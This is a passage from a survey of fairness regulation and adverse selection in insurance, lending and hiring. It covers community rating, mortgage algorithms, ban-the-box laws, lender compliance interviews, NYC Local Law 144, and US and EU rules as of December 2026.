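*Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (Buchmueller and DiNardo, 2002) compares New York with Pennsylvania, which had no reform, and Connecticut, which still let insurers vary prices by age and sex. It also uses employees of large firms, whom the law did not affect, as a comparison group within each state. The study involves no machine learning. Its data come from a national household survey covering 1987 to 1996.

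After the reform, fewer people in New York's small firms had insurance and those who did were older, but the same happened in the other two states. Buchmueller and DiNardo estimated essentially no effect on coverage for 1991 to 1996, the period they prefer, although the data are also consistent with a fall of about two percentage points. Over the full ten years, they estimated a fall of 1.6 points that was not statistically significant. They put less weight on this second estimate because coverage in New York had begun to fall behind Pennsylvania's well before the law. Neither estimate would capture a decline that took more than three years to develop.

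Many customers instead moved to health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which cost less but limit the choice of doctors and treatments. These plans appeal less to people who expect to be ill. Among small firms that provided insurance, the share offering an HMO rose by 25 percentage points in New York, about 23 points more than in the comparison states. In the individual market, HMOs' share of customers rose from 8% to 25% in two years.

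For each type of insurer, New York's insurance department tracked customers' expected medical costs, based on their age, sex and family size. In the table, 1 is the average for the whole market in 1993.

| | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield | 1.076 | 1.089 |
| Commercial insurers | 0.923 | 0.972 |
| HMOs | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| Whole market | 1.000 | 1.001 |

Every type of insurer ended up with costlier customers, although the average cost across the market hardly changed. This was possible because the people who moved to HMOs were younger than those who stayed in traditional plans but older than the HMOs' existing customers, so their move raised the average cost in both types of plan. An insurer looking only at its own books might have thought that the whole market was in a death spiral.

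Blue Cross and Blue Shield, the state's non-profit insurers, had already charged a shared price voluntarily and complained for years that competitors were taking their healthier customers. This fits the prediction that a shared price fails when rivals can ignore it. Policymakers said the law was meant to let the insurers compete on equal terms, and the difference in expected costs between the non-profits' customers and those of commercial insurers narrowed by about a quarter. Much of the difference remained because the law equalised prices only within each plan, so a young person in a cheap HMO no longer shared the costs of an older person in a traditional plan.

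Community rating appears to have caused more problems in the market for private policies that supplement Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Curto (2022) compared people living within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules, and found substantial adverse selection in the three states with community rating, one of which was New York. Those states also required insurers to accept every applicant, whereas the comparison states mainly protected people who had already bought a policy. People in the comparison states therefore had more reason to buy while healthy, so the results reflect this difference as well as community rating.

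### Switching between German health insurers

Before the EU ban on pricing insurance by sex, German private health insurers charged women more than men, while the country's social health insurance did not price by sex. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018) used a household survey to compare how often men and women switched between the two systems before and after December 2012. The study does not involve machine learning.

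The ban reduced women's private premiums relative to men's, and women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from social to private insurance. The effect was strongest among the self-employed and people in low-paid "mini-jobs", while civil servants showed no significant change. The ban did not measurably affect switching from private to social insurance, probably because German law restricts it.

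Demirci interprets these results as adverse selection, because private insurers attracted more women, who have higher health care costs on average. But those women would otherwise have stayed in social insurance, so the apparent adverse selection for private insurers spreads costs more evenly between the two systems. Unlike drivers in California, these customers could move between private insurance, where prices changed, and social insurance, where they did not.

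### Machine learning in a mortgage market

Of the studies in this section, *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines machine learning most directly. It uses records of American mortgages to predict default with both traditional and machine learning models, then puts the predictions into a model of the mortgage market to calculate whom lenders would approve and at what interest rate. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning.

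Machine learning made interest rates more unequal but helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. Its old model estimates a 12% risk for each of 100 people in group B, so none of them gets a loan. A better model estimates a 6% risk for half of them and 18% for the other half, so the lender approves the first half.

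The old model gives another 200 people, half from each group, a risk of 8%. The new model gives half of them a risk of 6% and the other half a risk of 10%. The 6% half has 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. All 200 still get loans, but their interest rates now depend on the new estimates. The average estimated risk falls to 7.6% for group A and rises to 8.4% for group B, so group B pays more on average.

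A more powerful model could widen the gap in two ways. It could combine permitted information to infer a borrower's race, as an insurer might infer a driver's sex from ownership of a pickup truck, or it could describe more accurately how that information relates to default. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the widening to the second. If they are right, removing proxies for race would leave most of the new inequality in place.

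These results are predictions of what would happen if lenders adopted machine learning, not observations of lenders that did. The study also does not test a fairness rule.

### Online lenders and racial gaps in interest rates

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates that real lenders charged. The mortgages were either backed by government-sponsored enterprises, which take on the risk of default, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). A lender that doesn't bear the risk of default has little reason to charge one borrower more than another who is equally risky.

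Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher rates than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that this cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In contrast, Black borrowers paid less than their risk would justify on the online personal loans that Coots and colleagues studied. A rate gap on guaranteed mortgages is more likely to reflect a markup than a misjudgement of risk. Borrowers can often pay a larger upfront fee to get a lower rate, so the gap in rates may differ from the gap in the total cost of the loan.

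The gap remained at fintech lenders, which process applications with algorithms. For mortgages backed by the enterprises, the gap was similar at fintech and other lenders. It was smaller at fintech lenders for FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Comparing types of lender does not isolate the effect of machine learning.

An earlier version of the paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), reached more optimistic conclusions. It estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. It also reported that discrimination was declining, and suggested that algorithmic lending might have increased competition or made it easier to shop around. By then, 45% of the largest American mortgage lenders offered loans online or through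 an app, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

The timing of the decline alone can't show whether it came from competition, easier shopping for loans, or other changes in the mortgage market over the same years. If competition caused it, that would fit the theory that rivals limit how much a lender can overcharge. A stronger test would compare racial gaps in places where new lenders arrived with gaps in similar places where they did not. Gaps were similar at fintech and other lenders, which suggests that the arrival of an algorithmic competitor doesn't guarantee equal rates, perhaps because it too can charge more to borrowers who compare fewer offers.

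### When employers can't ask about criminal records

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job applications, although employers can usually ask later. Supporters want people with records to have a better chance of an interview. But employers may instead guess who has a record.

Suppose 10 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B have a criminal record, and an employer refuses to interview anyone whose chance of having one is above 20%. If the employer can ask about records, it interviews 90 people from group A and 70 from group B. If it can't ask and relies on group averages, it interviews everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Using averages therefore helps the 10 people in group A who have records and hurts the 70 in group B who don't. American law forbids employers to do this when the groups are defined by race, but a rejected applicant would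 find it hard to prove that an employer had done so.

Real employers responded less drastically but in the same direction. According to the lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) found that ban-the-box laws increased callbacks for applicants with criminal records but reduced the chances of Black applicants. Demirci cites similar evidence from Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) and concludes from the two studies that Black men became less likely to get an interview or a job. Both studies concern employers' own judgements, not machine learning.

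California's law barred insurers from using gender, a protected characteristic, and they put more weight on ordinary information such as the type of car. The law still narrowed the gap between young men and women. Ban-the-box laws instead hide ordinary information, in this case criminal records, which gives employers a reason to use race. These laws widened the racial gap that many supporters hoped to reduce.

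Hiding a person's credit history creates the same problem. Demirci cites a 2016 study by Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson, which found that bans on employers' credit checks significantly reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* describes a similar trade-off in lending. When lenders lose access to records of past defaults, people who defaulted may find it easier to borrow, but those who never defaulted may be worse off because lenders can no longer tell the two groups apart.

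## Interviews and compliance studies on how fairness rules are applied

In most of the models described so far, a firm either meets or ignores an exact fairness criterion. Real rules are looser, and lenders and employers often decide for themselves how to test for a disparity, how much disparity to accept, and sometimes whether the rule covers them.

### How lenders test their models

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders apply fair lending law. The law has traditionally forbidden disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disadvantages a group without a good business reason. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator,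 removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026.

Every participant from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. The team usually rates each model by risk and checks whether any of its inputs act as substitutes for race or sex. Models that approve or price loans are then tested for disparate impact, often with the impact ratio. Outside mortgages, lenders rarely know their borrowers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

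One lender instead checked whether a model's predicted default rate for each group matched that group's past default rate. If the model didn't widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considered it low-risk. The hypothetical lender in the first section could pass this test by correctly predicting that 40% of group A and 70% of group B would default. Its impact ratio for group B was only 0.5, so another lender's team would have flagged the same model.

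When a test finds a disparity, many lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

The result depends heavily on how much performance a lender will give up. One participant described modellers whose original model scored 0.50 on a standard measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones. They would reject alternatives that scored 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. The table adds invented impact ratios to the scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48.

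| Loss of performance the lender accepts | Score of the fairest acceptable model | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Up to 2% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Up to 5% | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Three lenders have searched for a fairer model, but only one passes the four-fifths test. One participant asked why some lenders let an ageing model lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance before retraining it but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team.

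Disparate impact law lets a lender keep a disparity that it can justify, so the rule is much weaker than the fairness constraints in most theoretical models. It may also weaken as competition increases. If rivals can quickly take the safest customers from a lender whose model is slightly less accurate, the lender loses more money by adopting a fairer but less accurate model, and so has a better business reason to reject it. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every lender to accept the same loss of performance, and some participants wanted a number for that loss. Others had used the lack of guidance to try newer methods, which one engineer found far more effective than removing inputs.

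One lender often skipped the statistical test if a model used ordinary credit data, because it expected to defend the model as common practice. This defence could encourage lenders to use similar models and so make the same mistakes.

### Limits on using group data

In many of the theoretical models, a firm knows each applicant's group and can use it in its decisions. Real lenders worry that doing so would be disparate treatment. Many therefore keep data on race and sex from the people who build their models, and some also keep the results of fairness tests from them. One engineer said that modellers whose model failed a test would be told to change it, but not how.

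Another lender gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could use it. With enough attempts, the modellers could have found a model that removed the disparity without seeing the demographic data, and the lender regarded this as an indirect use of race.

Black and colleagues think lenders are too cautious about using data on group membership to develop models, but that caution still affects which academic remedies lenders will try. Hardt and colleagues proposed setting a separate cutoff for each group. This uses group membership in the decision itself, so it would be harder to defend than using group membership only to choose between finished models.

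### Why lenders comply

Fair lending examiners can inspect a lender routinely, without waiting for a complaint, while the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. Participants said examinations influenced their work more than private lawsuits did. One outside specialist said of lenders, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Another participant had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and doubted that insurers would start unless required to.

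Enforcement against one lender also affects others. A lawyer described using news of another company's settlement to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. In the earlier sections' simulations, rivals affect a firm only by changing who applies to it, so the simulations leave out this effect.

Examinations also influence what lenders leave out of their fairness testing. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Some teams spent much of their time documenting why a disparity was acceptable instead of reducing it.

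The interviews are good evidence of what people in these jobs do and why, but they can't show how common each practice is among lenders or whether borrowers received more loans as a result. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have presented their employers favourably.

Almost every large lender seems to have had a programme, but the programmes differed in strength, so the findings don't fit a simple division into compliant and non-compliant firms. A market could have full compliance on paper and still behave like one with partial compliance. The rules also didn't cover companies that only sell credit scores, even though one company's score can affect decisions at many lenders.

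### Missing audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law leaves it largely to employers to judge whether they are covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

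The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight may not need an audit, and outsiders can't tell from its website how it weighs the two.

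Compliance would be below 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, but 100% if it covered only the 18 with reports. *Null Compliance* therefore treats a missing report as a null result, not as evidence of a breach.

Later evidence suggests that some employers did break the rules. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites a 2025 New York State Comptroller review of 32 companies that the city had already examined. The city had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

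Dai and colleagues' curves for partial compliance could not be used to predict the effect of New York's law, even with an accurate compliance rate. In their model, compliant employers change whom they hire, whereas New York employers only have to audit a tool and publish the result. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city has confirmed that the law requires no specific action after a bad audit. Group B might therefore get no extra jobs even if every employer complied.

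Publishing a bad result can also help people who want to sue, so employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Suppose five employers use tools with an impact ratio of 0.9 and five use tools with a ratio of 0.7. If four of the employers with the lower ratio don't publish, the average published ratio is about 0.87, although the average for all ten is 0.8.

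Candidates would struggle to choose employers based on so few notices. Researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how useful the law was to job seekers, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that the law is falling short of its goals.

### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". But an executive order can't repeal a statute. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) acknowledges that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. A rejected job applicant can therefore still sue over a neutral test that excludes too many people from one group without good reason.

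Credit law has changed more. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since the 1970s. The CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, on the grounds that the Act's text doesn't mention effects. The earlier rule relied on congressional reports about the Act's purpose. Lower courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, according to Black and colleagues, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

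Four organisations sued the CFPB in May 2026 over its new Regulation B rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it applies for now. Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* argues that the rule reduces uncertainty and that the old test discouraged inclusive lending programmes. The National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs, expects many people to lose access to credit under the rule.

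The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which a lender could openly direct credit to a disadvantaged group. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). These programmes were probably the closest legal equivalent in American lending to a firm setting a lower cutoff for one group.

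The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems for hiring and credit assessment as high-risk. Duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then on, companies that supply these systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

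Some firms that use a supplier's system will have duties of their own. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that a lender must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses AI to judge creditworthiness. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do the same for most high-risk systems. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment, but it must tell workers' representatives before it introduces a high-risk system in the workplace, according to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR.

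| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who or what it measures | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment law (Title VII) | Disparate-impact claims still possible | One employer's selection for one position | Usually the applicants for that position |
| US mortgage law (Fair Housing Act) | Disparate-impact claims still possible | One lender's policy or model | Usually that lender's applicants |
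| US credit rules (Regulation B) | No disparate-impact test since July 2026 | Previously one lender's policy or model | Previously that lender's applicants, in most cases |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | One tool | People the tool has assessed, or test data |
| EU AI Act | Main duties start in December 2027 | One supplier's system, and some firms' use of it | Data for training and testing the system, and people whom its use affects |

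None of these rules measures what people end up with after applying to several firms. In Dai and colleagues' terms, they resemble local parity more than global parity, because they mostly compare groups within a firm's own pool of applicants. New York's audits may not even make that comparison, because an auditor can use test data if no historical data exist. The auditor can also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 199 people in an audit of 10,000.

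### Four ways to regulate a market

A regulator can set fairness standards for each firm, make firms disclose how they decide, send examiners to inspect them, or monitor outcomes across the market. Each approach needs different data and can detect different problems.

| Instrument | Data it needs | Gap it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-level mandate | One firm's decisions and its applicants' groups | Unequal treatment of groups by that firm |
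| Disclosure of decision rules | Inputs, cutoffs and any policy on groups | A policy that has no visible effect on the firm's results |
| Supervision | Models, test results and rejected alternatives | A fairer model that the firm chose not to use |
| Monitoring across firms | Decisions by several firms about the same people, their groups and later outcomes | A group whose deserving members are more likely to be rejected everywhere |

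A firm-level mandate is the simplest to write, but a conventional test can pass a firm just because its sample is small. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose passing a firm only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the permitted limits. If the limit is 5%, an insurer whose estimated price gap is 3%, plus or minus 1 point, would pass. If the margin were 4 points, the auditor would need more data. Their test is fairer to customers but more expensive for small insurers.

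Disclosure would help with the misleading audit in Dai and colleagues' simulation, where employers with and without a parity policy had the same selection rates. But an American employer that published a policy of hiring by race or sex might be publishing evidence of disparate treatment. Disclosing exact cutoffs could also help applicants manipulate their scores and help rivals copy the model. The EU's right to an explanation avoids some of these problems because it covers only the main elements of a decision and AI's role in it, but one person's explanation can't reveal a gap between groups.

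Supervision can reach further into a firm than either of these, but it is labour-intensive and mostly secret. Secrecy lets lenders speak frankly to examiners, but it also stops researchers and the public from seeing which methods work. Supervision also depends on who runs the agency. Before the CFPB changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would stop assessing bias on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues describe this as essentially the end of its disparate impact reviews, and the decision required no change in the law.

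An examiner with access to several lenders' models could in principle run them on the same applicants and count how many deserving people in each group were rejected by every model. But each examination that participants described covered only one lender.

Outsiders can already monitor prices across firms without the firms' cooperation. Huang and Hooker used quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, in 923 zip codes. Every insurer's quotes were higher in areas with a non-white majority than in white areas with similar risk, by between $34 and $158 a year. If each insurer's gap were the same everywhere, shopping around would lower the bill for a driver in a minority area, but the cheapest policy there would still cost at least $34 a year more than the cheapest in a comparable white area.

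The standard test for whether zip codes act as a substitute for race flagged none of the 34 insurers. That test overstates the uncertainty because it treats two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With a corrected formula, Huang and Hooker flagged 16. Insurers have disputed the underlying measure of risk, which is an average for each area rather than each company's own estimate. The quotes also don't show which policies people bought.

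Monitoring approvals is harder because it requires linking the applications one person makes to different firms. American mortgage lenders publish data on individual loans, which can reveal patterns across the market even without such links. A separate CFPB (2026) rule sets new data collection requirements for small-business loans, which lenders must meet from 1 January 2028. The agency has narrowed what they must collect, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026).

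The pymetrics study showed that hiring vendors already hold some of the linked records, although many of the applicants had not stated their race. Auditors may hold some too. AI Audits USA cites a study in which three firms produced more than half of New York's published audits, so a few auditors may have seen data from many employers, though their contracts might not let them combine it.

Regulators would need similar data to run a system of taxes and subsidies.

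Privacy law can limit bias testing across firms. Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has let more firms use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data isn't enough. It doesn't require firms that merely use a high-risk system to run such tests. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies wanted this exception to remain strictly limited. One condition is that nobody outside the firm may have access to the data, so two lenders couldn't use the exception to exchange applicants' ethnicity and check whether they were rejecting the same people. A statistics agency that already held this information might be able to match it to both lenders' decisions, but it would need its own legal authority.

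The firm must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the normal retention period ends first. This protects applicants against data leaks, but makes it harder to find out several years later whether the people a lender rejected found credit elsewhere or stopped applying.
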